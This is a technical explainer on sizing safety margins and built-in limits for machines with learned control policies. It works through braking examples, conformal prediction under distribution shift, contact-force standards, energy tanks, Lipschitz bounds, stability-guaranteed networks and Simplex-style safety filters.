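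Measures of unfamiliarity are also less dependable than measurements of distance because they usually come from a trained model. The stair-climbing network outputs an uncertainty for each point on its planned path. Dong and colleagues found that these uncertainties matched the actual errors well on the training data but were too small on the test data. The network had learned the size of its errors in familiar places, and its errors were larger elsewhere.

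A known physical fact can sometimes expose a confident mistake. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) used a network to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image. The corners give eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two extra pieces of information for a check. The software searches for the position and orientation that best fit all four corners, given the known shape of the runway. If even the best fit is poor, at least one corner must be wrong.

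In one image the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The researchers then introduced an error of this size into the predictions for their whole validation set, and the check clearly separated the altered cases from the normal ones. This test covered only one kind of artificial error. The check also relies on the network's own uncertainty estimates, and it does not detect errors that shift all the corners together in a way that still fits the runway's shape.

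### Gain margin, phase margin and Doyle's result

The margins so far measure how close a machine is to harm at one moment. Control engineers use two others to measure how much the machine can change before its controller stops working. Both apply to feedback loops, in which a controller measures an error and corrects it.

The gain margin is the factor by which the machine's response to commands can grow or shrink before the loop becomes unstable, meaning that its corrections make errors grow. A steering loop with an upper gain margin of 2 stays stable as long as the steering responds less than twice as strongly as the designer assumed.

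The phase margin describes how much extra delay the loop can tolerate. A correction that arrives late can add to the error instead of reducing it. Engineers measure the lag at the frequency where the loop returns an error at its original size, and they express it in degrees, where 360 degrees is one full cycle. With a phase margin of 60 degrees at one cycle per second, the loop tolerates up to a sixth of a second of extra delay. A new camera that adds 50 milliseconds uses 18 of the 60 degrees.

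In the 1960s and 1970s, control theorists developed optimal controllers, which minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort for machines that obey linear equations. If such a controller can measure the machine's entire state, such as every position and speed, it has generous margins. It stays stable if the machine's response falls to just above half its expected strength or rises by any amount, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

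Sensors on real machines rarely measure the full state, so designers add a Kalman filter, which makes the best estimate of the state from noisy measurements. The combination is called an LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) controller. It is also optimal, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margins.

Doyle's proof is a small example, an unstable machine with two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. Let m be the machine's true response divided by the response that the controller assumes, so that m = 1 means a perfect model. The loop can be stable only if

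m < 1 + 1/(d × f), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

Here q is the weight the designer puts on errors, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances the filter expects. If both equal 1, the loop becomes unstable when the machine responds about 5.6 percent more strongly than expected. If both equal 1,000, it becomes unstable when the response is less than a tenth of one percent stronger than expected. Each of these controllers is optimal for the problem its designer set, but raising q to reduce errors also makes the loop less tolerant of a stronger response.

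Doyle chose an extreme example, and many LQG controllers have reasonable margins, but he advised testing the margins of each design. His result concerns linear controllers and does not carry over directly to neural networks. It does show that a controller can be optimal under assumed conditions and still tolerate very little change. Training a policy also optimises a score under assumed conditions, and a high score does not show how much the machine can change before the policy fails. A designer who wants that tolerance has to specify it as a separate requirement and measure it.

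### A vehicle that sees 30 metres ahead

Sizing a margin means turning assumptions about sensing, reaction and physics into a limit on what the machine may do. Take a vehicle that detects obstacles at a distance D of 30 metres and needs a time t of 0.5 seconds before its brakes act. From speed v, with deceleration a, it stops within

vt + v²/(2a).

The first term adds the distance covered during the reaction time, which the earlier example of a car and a wall left out. Setting the total equal to D and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

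v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aD).

On the surfaces in its training data, the vehicle can brake at 6 m/s². The formula gives −3 + √(9 + 360) = 16.2 m/s, or 58 km/h. At that speed, the vehicle travels 8.1 metres before the brakes act and 21.9 metres while braking.

If the vehicle is on a surface that its training data did not contain, where it can brake at only 2 m/s², the highest safe speed becomes −1 + √(1 + 120) = 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. At that speed, it travels 5 metres while reacting and 25 while braking.

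If the policy does not recognise the surface and keeps driving at 16.2 metres per second, the vehicle needs about 74 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the vehicle has 21.9 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at 13.2 metres per second (48 km/h), having lost less than a fifth of its speed under full braking.

The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for on the slippery surface.

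| Sensing range | Reaction time | Braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 10.0 m/s |
| 30 m | 0.25 s | 2 m/s² | 10.5 m/s |
| 60 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 14.5 m/s |
| 15 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 6.8 m/s |
| 30 m | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 7.3 m/s |

A faster computer that halves the reaction time adds only half a metre per second, while a sensor with twice the range adds 4.5, provided it still works at that range in bad weather.

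### Sizing for the worst case

A cautious designer might limit the vehicle to 10 metres per second everywhere. Like the slow delivery robot described earlier, the vehicle would not need to recognise the surface, and a drive that cannot exceed this speed would enforce the limit mechanically.

The protection holds only if the vehicle can brake at 2 m/s² or more. On ice that allows 1 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second needs 55 metres to stop. Worst-case sizing therefore requires a bound on conditions the designer has not seen. Some bounds come from physics. A motor has a maximum torque, and a falling object cannot accelerate faster than gravity pulls it. The operator can create others, for example by keeping the vehicle indoors or off the road in freezing weather. But no law of physics sets a useful minimum for a road's grip or a maximum for a neural network's error.

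Combining worst-case assumptions also lowers the safe speed. If the designer assumes that the sensor sees only 15 metres, that the reaction takes a full second and that braking is 2 m/s², the highest safe speed falls to 6 metres per second. Assuming all three at once can be reasonable, because a snowstorm can shorten the view and reduce grip together. Multiplying the separate probabilities of poor visibility and poor grip would make the combination look much rarer than it is.

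### Sizing from data with conformal prediction

Statistical sizing sets the margin from recorded errors instead of an assumed bound. Suppose a network predicts how hard the vehicle can brake from sensor readings of the road. The designer wants to know how much to subtract from the prediction to be safe in 95 percent of stops.

A popular method is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out in a few steps. Applied to the vehicle, it works like this:

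1. Collect calibration data that the network did not see in training. Here they are n = 99 test stops, each with a predicted and a measured braking rate.
2. Choose a score that is larger when the prediction is worse. Here the score is the shortfall, the predicted rate minus the measured one.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, here 0.05. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Since 100 × 0.95 = 95, this is the 95th smallest shortfall. Suppose it is 1 m/s².
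4. Subtract this threshold from every new prediction. If the network predicts 7 m/s², the vehicle plans on 6 and may drive at 16.2 metres per second.

The guarantee holds if the 99 calibration stops and the next stop are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 results is equally likely. The new shortfall is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest), so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score.

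The argument holds even if the network is poor or the errors don't follow a bell curve. A poor network results in a large threshold and a slow vehicle.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all kinds of stops. If 4 percent of stops happen on wet leaves and the brakes fall short in every one of them, the overall success rate can still be 95 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating separately for each group as a remedy, but the designer has to know the groups and have data from each.

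The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets that the designer might have collected. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested the method on predictions of where vehicles would go, using 1,000 random splits between calibration and test data. The target for coverage, the share of true outcomes inside the predicted region, was 90 percent. Average coverage met the target, but only 55.4 percent of the individual splits did, and a designer has only one calibration set. More demanding versions of the method give high confidence in the particular threshold obtained, but they usually require a larger margin.

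Guaranteeing a low error rate takes a lot of data. The procedure gives a finite threshold only if the error rate α is at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of test stops. A 5 percent error rate therefore requires at least 19 test stops, and a one-in-a-million rate requires at least 999,999. A vehicle that makes 100 stops a day with a 5 percent error rate will overestimate its braking about five times a day. Most of those stops won't be emergencies, but the rate is far higher than people expect of a safety system.

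### When new data differ from the calibration data

The surface described earlier allows braking of only 2 m/s². If it looks like ordinary wet asphalt, the network still predicts 7 m/s², so the shortfall is 5. If no calibration stop had a shortfall above 1.5, the new score always ranks last out of 100, and coverage on this surface is zero. The calculation behind the 95 percent contains no mistake, but it assumes that the new score is equally likely to take any rank, which is not true here.

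If a tenth of all stops happen on this surface, coverage across all stops falls to about 0.9 × 95, or 85.5 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates give a general limit on how far coverage can fall. Let ε be a distance between the old and new distributions that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If all calibration points count equally, coverage is at least about 1 − α − 2ε. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this bound guarantees about 75 percent coverage. Once ε reaches about 0.48, it guarantees nothing. In practice, nobody knows ε exactly beforehand.

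*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows the effect in a warning system with a target miss rate of 5 percent. The researchers varied how often the robot started in the upper half of a room, which changed the mix of failures it encountered. When a quarter or half of the calibration runs had started there, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent however often later runs did. When none had, the calibration data lacked a type of failure that occurred in those runs, and the miss rate rose substantially as such starts became more common.

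Other robots show similar limits. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for a robot moving among pedestrians could temporarily fall below its 90 percent target in unfamiliar scenes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets alarm thresholds for a two-armed robot using only normal runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. The paper notes that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings weaken this guarantee.

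Several methods try to restore the guarantee, but each needs some knowledge of the change. One gives more weight to calibration points that resemble the new conditions. This works if the mix of inputs has changed but each input still leads to the same range of outcomes. The slippery surface violates that condition because the same image now goes with much weaker braking.

Robust conformal prediction raises the threshold to cover every distribution within a distance of the calibration data that the designer chooses. To cover the slippery surface, the threshold would have to rise from 1 to 5 m/s², and the designer would have to know that such a shortfall was possible. The designer therefore needs the same bound that worst-case sizing required.

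*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the guesswork by measuring something about the conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic calibration data for the measured value, and a robust allowance covers the difference between synthetic and real data. In the paper's simulations of a vehicle among other moving agents, the method kept its intended level of safety under several shifts, while an earlier method without these corrections had more safety violations. The method depends on having a measurable quantity that captures the change, and a camera may not provide one for a surface that looks like wet asphalt.

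*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) estimates the loss of coverage using new inputs whose correct answers are unknown. It also notes that exchangeability is hard to verify and that real data often violate it. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold as errors come in, so they need the correct answers during operation. A vehicle can get these by measuring how hard it braked, but only after braking. Dong and colleagues judged the adaptive approach impractical for the stair-climbing robot because a person would have to mark the correct path.

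Recorded errors can give an efficient margin for conditions that the data cover. For other conditions, the designer needs to use a physical bound, restrict where the machine operates, or accept a risk that they cannot quantify from the data.

### What too much margin costs

At 10 metres per second the vehicle takes 100 seconds to travel a kilometre, compared with 62 seconds at 16.2 metres per second. If slippery surfaces make up one percent of its route, it takes the extra 38 seconds per kilometre on the other 99 percent as well. Slow driving can also be hazardous when the surrounding traffic moves faster.

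A margin that is too large can also make the task impossible. A robot 60 centimetres wide has 20 centimetres to spare on each side of a one-metre doorway. If it must keep 25 centimetres from every wall, it cannot go through. Its operator may then switch the margin off, which leaves less protection than a 15-centimetre margin would have given.

Too much caution in one part of a system may weaken another. In the runway check, if the network overstates its uncertainty, the test treats larger disagreements between the corners as normal and misses more errors.

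Changing the margin also changes the machine's behaviour. A car that keeps unusually far from other vehicles sees scenes that human drivers seldom recorded, and its policy may be less accurate there. Calibration data collected under the old margin may then no longer represent the car's errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) addresses this problem for teams of robots. The robots carry out a batch of missions with the current margins, calculate new margins from the errors, and add an allowance for how much the errors could change once the new margins take effect. The designer must be able to bound that change, and the robots must collect fresh data every round.

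## Limits built into the machine and the network

Unlike a margin calibrated on recorded errors, a built-in limit does not require data from the conditions the machine will meet. Designers can place such limits in the body, the motors, the controller around the policy, or the policy network itself. Limits in the body depend on simple physics. The guarantees from limits closer to the network depend more on a mathematical model of the machine, which can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

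### Mass, softness and speed

When a robot arm bumps into a person, the force depends on the arm's speed v, its moving mass m and the stiffness k of the contact. If the contact behaves like a spring, the arm's kinetic energy, ½mv², goes into compressing it, and the peak force is

F = v√(km).

Suppose that 4 kg of the arm is moving, that the person's chest and any padding together have a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and that the person does not move back. To keep the peak force below 280 newtons, the arm must stay below 0.89 metres per second. Reducing the moving mass to a quarter, or adding padding that reduces the stiffness to a quarter, would let the arm move twice as fast with the same peak force. This speed limit does not depend on the policy or the camera, so it holds even if the policy mistakes the person for an object.

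The moving mass includes the motors. If a motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, its rotor's inertia is multiplied by 10,000 at the joint. Some designers therefore put a spring between the gearbox and the limb, so that in a collision the spring gives way before the limb has to turn the motor.

Software can imitate a spring, but it responds only at its next update. In the chest example, the force peaks about 20 milliseconds after contact, the interval between commands from a policy that runs 50 times a second. The policy in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, by He and Nakamura (2026), runs at that rate, with a simpler position controller beneath it. They trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, penalizing it whenever its stiffness exceeded a chosen limit.

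In simulation, researchers pulled the robot's hand down with a force of 40 newtons. The measured stiffness was about 1,000 newtons per metre when the stiffness limit was 1,000, but about 400 when the limit was 200, twice the intended maximum. A penalty in training makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. On the real robot, the researchers dropped a 2.5 kg weight tied to the hand by a rope. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the softer policy and in 2.4 seconds with a policy trained without the penalty.

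A softer arm is less accurate because it sags more under whatever it carries. At the measured stiffnesses, the 40-newton pull moves the hand about 10 centimetres on the soft setting and about 4 centimetres on the stiff one.

### Contact limits for robots beside people

The 280-newton figure follows from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It distinguishes quasi-static contact, which clamps or presses a part of the body, from transient contact, a bump from which the person can recoil. According to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a supplier's guide, the limit for the chest is 140 newtons in quasi-static contact and about twice that in transient contact. The guide adds that many installers wrongly apply the 140-newton limit to every contact.

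According to Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, the specification divides the body into 29 areas and sets each limit at the onset of pain. Force limits apply to blunt contacts and pressure limits to narrower ones. The specification does not allow impacts to the head or neck. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* describes the University of Mainz study of 100 volunteers that produced many of the values. Others come from the literature, and Fraunhofer IFF lists those as unverified.

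In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its two-part safety standard for industrial robots, and moved the content of ISO/TS 15066 into it. According to The Robot Report, Part 1 now includes requirements for robots meant for collaborative work. Part 2, on complete installations, now covers the methods of collaboration, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. One method is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. It works only if the sensors detect the person. Another, power and force limiting, keeps any contact mild, so it still protects someone the sensors have missed.

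The contact area matters as much as the force. A draft ISO standard for machinery in general, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, limits the mildest class of impacts to 0.18 joules per square centimetre. If the 4 kg arm touches a person over 10 square centimetres, the limit is 1.8 joules, which the arm reaches at 0.95 metres per second. Over 0.8 square centimetres, the smallest area in the draft, the speed limit falls to 0.27 metres per second.

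A force cap can therefore stop protecting people when the robot picks something up. Control Design reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked a safety conference whether a weak, force-limited robot is acceptable for collaborative work if it is handling a knife. A household robot with a learned policy may pick up objects its designers never considered. Even if its motors are weak, the force they apply through a blade can cause a serious wound.

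### Caps on torque and working area

Motors produce torque, so a designer has to convert a force limit into a torque limit. If an arm reaches 70 centimetres from its shoulder joint, a torque of 98 newton metres produces a force of 140 newtons at the hand. At half that reach, the same torque produces 280 newtons. To keep the force from exceeding 140 newtons in either position, the designer must halve the torque limit to 49 newton metres. This reduces the most the outstretched arm can hold from about 14 kg to about 7 kg, before allowing for the arm's own weight.

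A small motor enforces this limit physically. A cap in the motor's electronics depends on a working current sensor, but not on identifying the object or person in front of the robot. Both methods limit only what the motor adds. An arm that is already moving still has kinetic energy, so designers also need a speed limit.

Designers can also restrict where the machine goes. A rail or a mechanical end stop keeps it within bounds without any sensing. A virtual fence is easier to move, but it depends on an accurate position estimate and must be set far enough from the hazard for the machine to stop in time. Neither kind of barrier prevents a collision with an unexpected object inside the permitted area.

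### Passivity and energy tanks

Even a weak, slow robot arm can become unstable on contact. It may bounce off a hard surface, push back harder and bounce again, with each cycle larger than the last. Growing oscillations need energy, so one way to stop them is to limit how much energy the controller can supply.

A system is passive if its stored energy never grows by more than the energy it receives from outside:

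E(t) − E(0) ≤ ∫ F·v dt, with the integral running from time 0 to t.

Here E is the energy stored in the robot and its controller, F is the force the surroundings exert on the robot, and v is the robot's velocity at the point of contact. A wall, a cushion or a loose box is passive too. When two passive systems touch, each can return only the energy it stored or received, so their total energy cannot exceed its starting value and the oscillations cannot keep growing. This holds for any passive object, so the designer doesn't need to know what the object is made of.

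A policy that adjusts the robot's stiffness can break this rule. Suppose the controller imitates a spring stretched by 3 centimetres. At a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, the spring stores 0.135 joules. If the policy then raises the stiffness to 1,000 newtons per metre, the stored energy rises to 0.45 joules, and the motors have to supply the extra 0.315 joules. The policy could add energy in each cycle by stiffening the spring when it is stretched and softening it when it is relaxed.

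An energy tank prevents this from continuing indefinitely. The tank is a number in the software that starts at a fixed amount and falls as the controller supplies energy. A tank that starts at 6 joules allows 19 such increases. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025), an empty tank blocks any further increase in stiffness, and the arm continues under ordinary spring-like control. This version also limits how fast energy can leave the tank.

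The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The object has no power source of its own. A conveyor belt or a person pushing back can add energy.
- The software calculates the energy correctly, which requires accurate velocities and torques.
- The motors carry out the commands without much delay.
- Nothing refills the tank except energy that actually returns to the controller.

Passive contact can still hurt people. Six joules can accelerate the 4 kg arm to 1.7 metres per second, and at that speed the earlier formula gives a peak force of almost 550 newtons. Limiting power helps, but power is force times speed, so an arm that has almost stopped can press hard while using very little power. The tank therefore needs to be combined with force and speed limits.

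Zhang and colleagues tested energy tanks on a robot arm navigating a maze by touch alone. They trained policies in simulation under different energy limits, with a separate 40-newton limit on contact force. They ran each policy 300 times under the limits it had trained with.

| Energy limits | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 8 joules | 99.3% |
| 4 joules | 91.3% |
| 8 joules, and at most 0.7 watts | 62% |

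All 26 failed runs with the 4-joule limit emptied the tank. The 62 percent is an average over three separately trained policies with very different results, so it is a poor estimate of how much a flow limit hurts performance in general.

In a second set of tests, the researchers added a layer between the policy and the motors that enforced an energy budget of 6 joules and a flow limit of 0.5 watts. The policy trained with no energy limits consistently exceeded the flow limit without this layer, but completed its runs within both limits when the layer was on. Another policy still exceeded the 40-newton force limit twice with the layer on. In this maze, the limits reduced performance more when applied during training than when applied to the finished policy.

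The researchers also tested each policy three times on a real Franka Panda arm. The policies trained with energy limits succeeded every time. The policy trained without them failed once, by pressing too hard at a turn, but three trials per policy are too few to establish a difference.

### A learned correction of limited size

A designer can keep a conventional controller and let the network adjust its commands. The final command is the conventional one plus a learned correction. A simple clipping step caps the size of that correction, so the network has only limited influence even if it outputs nonsense.

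Take a car whose learned correction may change its sideways acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s². If the network applies the full correction for 2 seconds and nothing else reacts, the car ends up

½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1 metre

from the path that the conventional controller would have taken. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so this cap is too generous. To stay in the lane for those 2 seconds, the car needs a cap of about 0.42 m/s².

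The time limit matters even more than the cap. The same correction moves the car 25 metres if it is held for 10 seconds. After 2 seconds, the car is moving sideways at 1 metre per second, and it continues to drift when the correction ends. The conventional controller normally steers the car back. A designer who does not want to rely on this response has to cap the accumulated displacement as well as the acceleration.

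A tight cap also limits how much the network can help. If the conventional controller is steering a vehicle toward a parked car and the vehicle needs to move 2 metres sideways within 2 seconds, a correction that can move it only 1 metre in that time cannot prevent the collision. Bounded corrections therefore suit machines whose conventional controller is already safe but slow or imprecise. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, a 2025 paper, starts from this arrangement. The safe controller runs alone at first because the network's initial correction is zero, and the network stays switched off near the target state. Training then improves performance, and an extra step adjusts the network's weights to preserve safety.

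Designers can cap the correction in several places. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) describes a correction built from features, their weights and an overall gain, each with its own maximum. The method raises the gain when tracking errors persist and lets it decay otherwise. It also suppresses corrections that oppose the original command. That rule reduces interference but would be unhelpful if the original command were the dangerous one.

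*VITAL* (2026) applies the idea to a learned driving planner instead of a conventional controller. After training the planner, the researchers freeze it and train a second network to adjust its plan along six fixed patterns of sideways and forward movement. A zero correction returns the original plan exactly. The paper does not claim that every permitted correction is safe. Because the frozen planner has also learned from data, it may plan badly in an unfamiliar scene, and a small correction would not fix a bad plan.

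Capping the size of the network's correction also does not guarantee stability. In a control loop with margins as thin as those in Doyle's example, the network and the controller can react to each other and make the machine oscillate, even while the correction stays within its cap.

### Lipschitz bounds

A limit inside the network can control how sharply its output responds to a change in its input. A policy π has a Lipschitz bound L if, for any two inputs x and y,

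‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

The bars denote size, so the output can change by at most L times the change in the input. If a lane-keeping policy has a bound of 10 degrees of steering per metre of measured position, a 5-centimetre sensor error can change the steering by at most half a degree.

A typical network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each number, and repeats. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. If the simple functions do not stretch distances, the product of these values over all layers is a valid L. For example, values of 2, 3 and 1.5 give an L of 9. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) divide every matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer stretches distances, and then scale the last layer to get the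 L they want. When they trained a 100 kg humanoid robot this way, it vibrated less, its control was about as stable as with an older method that penalises steep responses, and training needed far less graphics-card memory.

The calculated bound on a network's sensitivity is often much larger than its real sensitivity, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) therefore treats such bounds as conservative upper limits.

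A bound that is too low makes the policy sluggish. He and Nakamura found that a bound of 2.0 was close to the lowest that worked for their humanoid, and that going much lower made its control unstable. At 2.0, average energy use in simulated walking was about a third lower than with an unconstrained policy, although individual runs varied widely. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that a single bound for all inputs can also rule out the best policy. For example, a driver needs to respond gently on an open road but sharply when a child runs into it.

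A smooth policy can still make a joint stiff. In He and Nakamura's robot, the policy sets target positions for the joints, and a lower-level controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring. If the policy doesn't respond to a push at all, the joint is as stiff as that spring. To make the joint softer, the policy has to move the target in the direction of the push, which requires some sensitivity to the push.

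Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, turn the bound into a guarantee for policies that imitate demonstrations. If sensor errors never exceed a small size ε, the policy's total reward falls by at most αLε, where α depends on the task. The guarantee can be weak. Suppose each step earns a reward of at most 1, each step's reward counts 1 percent less than the previous step's, and the task's own sensitivity constants are both 1. The total reward cannot exceed 100, but α is 10,000, so the guarantee is useful only if Lε is below 0.01.

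Far from the training data, the bound allows almost any command. If the lane-keeping policy receives a position 3 metres from the nearest one it trained on, its steering may differ by up to 30 degrees from the command it learned there. That may be the car's full steering range, in which case every possible command satisfies the bound, whether or not it is right.

A low L can even make the controller less safe. If clear ice looks almost like wet asphalt, the two images are close together, so a policy with a low L must give almost the same command for both. A network that always outputs "straight ahead" has an L of zero, but it cannot steer around a wall.

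Camera images add a further difficulty, because the distance between two images is a poor guide to how much their contents differ. If evening light dims each of an image's million brightness values, which range from 0 to 1, by 0.01, the usual measure of distance gives 10. If a distant pedestrian changes 100 of those values by 0.5, it gives 5. The bound therefore permits a stronger reaction to the dimmer light than to the pedestrian.

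### Policies that are stable whatever their weights

Some network designs guarantee stability before training starts. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is a network with an internal memory, and its designers calculate its weights from freely adjustable numbers by formulas that always give a contracting network. Contraction means that two runs with the same inputs but different starting states converge:

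distance after t steps ≤ βαᵗ × distance at the start, with α below 1.

The constant β allows for a temporary increase. Earlier, an error of one millimetre that grew by a tenth per step reached almost 12 centimetres after 50 steps. If the same error shrinks by a tenth per step instead, it ends at about 0.005 millimetres.

A stable network can still destabilise a machine once it is part of a feedback loop. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) deal with this by changing the network's input. They start with a conventional controller that already stabilises the machine. An observer, a program containing a model of the machine, predicts each sensor reading. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) receives only the difference between prediction and measurement, the "surprise", and adds a correction to the conventional controller's command.

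The observer also receives the REN's correction. If the observer's model is exact, it predicts the correction's effect, so that effect does not appear in the next prediction error. The REN then does not respond to its own commands and cannot start a growing oscillation. Engineers have long used this arrangement, called the Youla parameterisation, for linear controllers.

If the model is wrong, part of the REN's own effect appears in the prediction error it receives as input, which creates a feedback loop. Guaranteeing stability then also requires μγ to be below 1, where μ is the most that the machine and observer can amplify the REN's correction before it returns, and γ is the REN's Lipschitz bound. Under this condition, the signal shrinks on every trip around the loop. If μ is 4, for example, γ must stay below 0.25. The designer has to estimate μ, which Barbara and colleagues call a critical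 quantity that still needs tight estimates for complex machines such as robots.

The researchers tested the method on the machine from Doyle's proof, where the best controller is close to instability. Each training run lasted 100 simulated seconds. For comparison, they also trained RENs on raw sensor readings. Some of these looked stable for 100 seconds but diverged in longer runs. The policies that received only surprises stayed stable throughout, and their performance came close to the theoretical optimum. In another simulation, the researchers rewarded the policy for minimizing control effort. Doing nothing would have earned the best score but let the machine become unstable. The policy learned to save effort while keeping the machine stable.

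These examples are small simulated systems with good models. The guarantee is also weaker when a machine is nonlinear, has incomplete sensors and meets unknown disturbances, because it then ensures only that the machine stays within a certain distance of its undisturbed path. For example, if errors shrink by a tenth per step and each step adds a disturbance of at most 1 millimetre, that distance is 10 millimetres. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (2026) describes a related method that needs only a linear controller that works near the desired state, but it leaves model uncertainty to future work.

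Stability also doesn't guarantee that a controller avoids harm, because a car can return smoothly to its planned path after every gust of wind and still hit a lorry parked on that path.

### Widening the training data

The most direct response to unfamiliar conditions is to train the controller on more of them. In domain randomisation, engineers draw the simulator's friction, mass, delay or lighting at random from chosen ranges for each run. Training with braking rates from 2 to 8 m/s² covers the slippery surface on which the vehicle in the earlier example failed.

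Training under varied simulated conditions extends the range in which the policy may work, but it places no bound on what the policy does outside that range. On ice that allows only 1 m/s² of deceleration, the policy may brake early, brake late or swerve. Good average results can also hide gaps inside the range. If a simulator varies ten properties independently, and the policy is reliable only when every property is in the middle 90 percent of its range, the policy copes with about 35 percent of the combinations.

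Wider ranges can also reduce performance. If the policy cannot tell a slippery surface from a dry one, it must either drive slowly on both or sometimes crash on the slippery one. Which behavior it learns depends on how often each surface appears in training and how heavily the reward penalizes a crash.

Barbara and colleagues compared randomised training with and without a stability guarantee. The task was to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, with the pole's mass drawn at random between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. One policy added corrections from an LSTM, a common type of network with memory, to a conventional controller. It performed well over most of the range but became unstable with the lightest poles, even though its training had included them. The instability appeared only in runs longer than the training runs. The policy built from a REN and an observer stayed stable over the whole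 range, and its performance was close to the best achievable. The researchers acknowledge that longer training runs and more tuning might have produced stable networks without the special design.

That policy also depended on the range of pole masses. The researchers had chosen a conventional controller that was stable for every mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, and they set the REN's Lipschitz bound from the same set of models. If the pole weighed 0.05 kg, neither policy would have a guarantee. A cap on the cart's motor would still limit how hard it could push, but that alone would not keep the pole upright.

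## Filters that check commands against a physical model

A safety filter predicts where each command will take the machine from its current state, and changes only the commands that would lead to harm. A cap on a cart's motor, by contrast, restricts every command in the same way, whether or not the pole is about to fall. Designers can train a filter on data, even on camera images, but older types of filter use equations of motion with measured quantities such as mass and grip.

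### Two controllers and a switch

The simplest design, known as Simplex, combines an unverified controller, a verified fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons et al., 2025) describes its use in a US Air Force research programme, where neural networks steer simulated satellites around another spacecraft to inspect it. At each step, the software predicts the state that the network's command would produce. It sends that command to the thrusters if the predicted state is in the set of safe states, and otherwise sends the fallback controller's command.

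The car from earlier travels at 20 m/s and brakes at up to 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. When it is 27 metres from a wall, the policy commands it to accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The car would then be 25.0 metres from the wall at 20.2 m/s and would need 25.5 metres to stop, so the rule rejects the command and brakes. A rule that checked only the present state would have allowed the command, because the car still had 2 metres of margin.

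Engineers then have to verify the fallback, the rule and the model of the car, but not the policy. This avoids a lot of work, because proving things about a neural network directly is still difficult. Hobbs and colleagues report proving that one network would always dock a spacecraft from anywhere in a bounded region, and never at an unsafe speed. However, the motion was two-dimensional, and they note that such proofs are still limited to networks with few inputs and outputs and to fairly simple dynamics.

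A filter can also affect what the policy learns. Hobbs and colleagues found that networks trained with a filter came to rely on it in risky states, unless the reward penalised each intervention. A policy that relies on the filter may look safe in every test but be unsafe as soon as the filter is off or wrong.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

Fighter aircraft have used a switch of this kind for more than a decade. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, where lift is five times the aircraft's weight. It activates automatically, but the pilot can override it.

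The system has to act late, because pilots fly low on purpose. According to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, it must activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The right moment depends on the dive. At a constant 200 metres per second, a 5 g pull-up loses about 135 metres of height from a 30-degree dive and 480 metres from a 60-degree dive, not counting the time needed to roll level. A fixed minimum height would therefore trigger the system too early in the shallower dive or too late in the steeper one.

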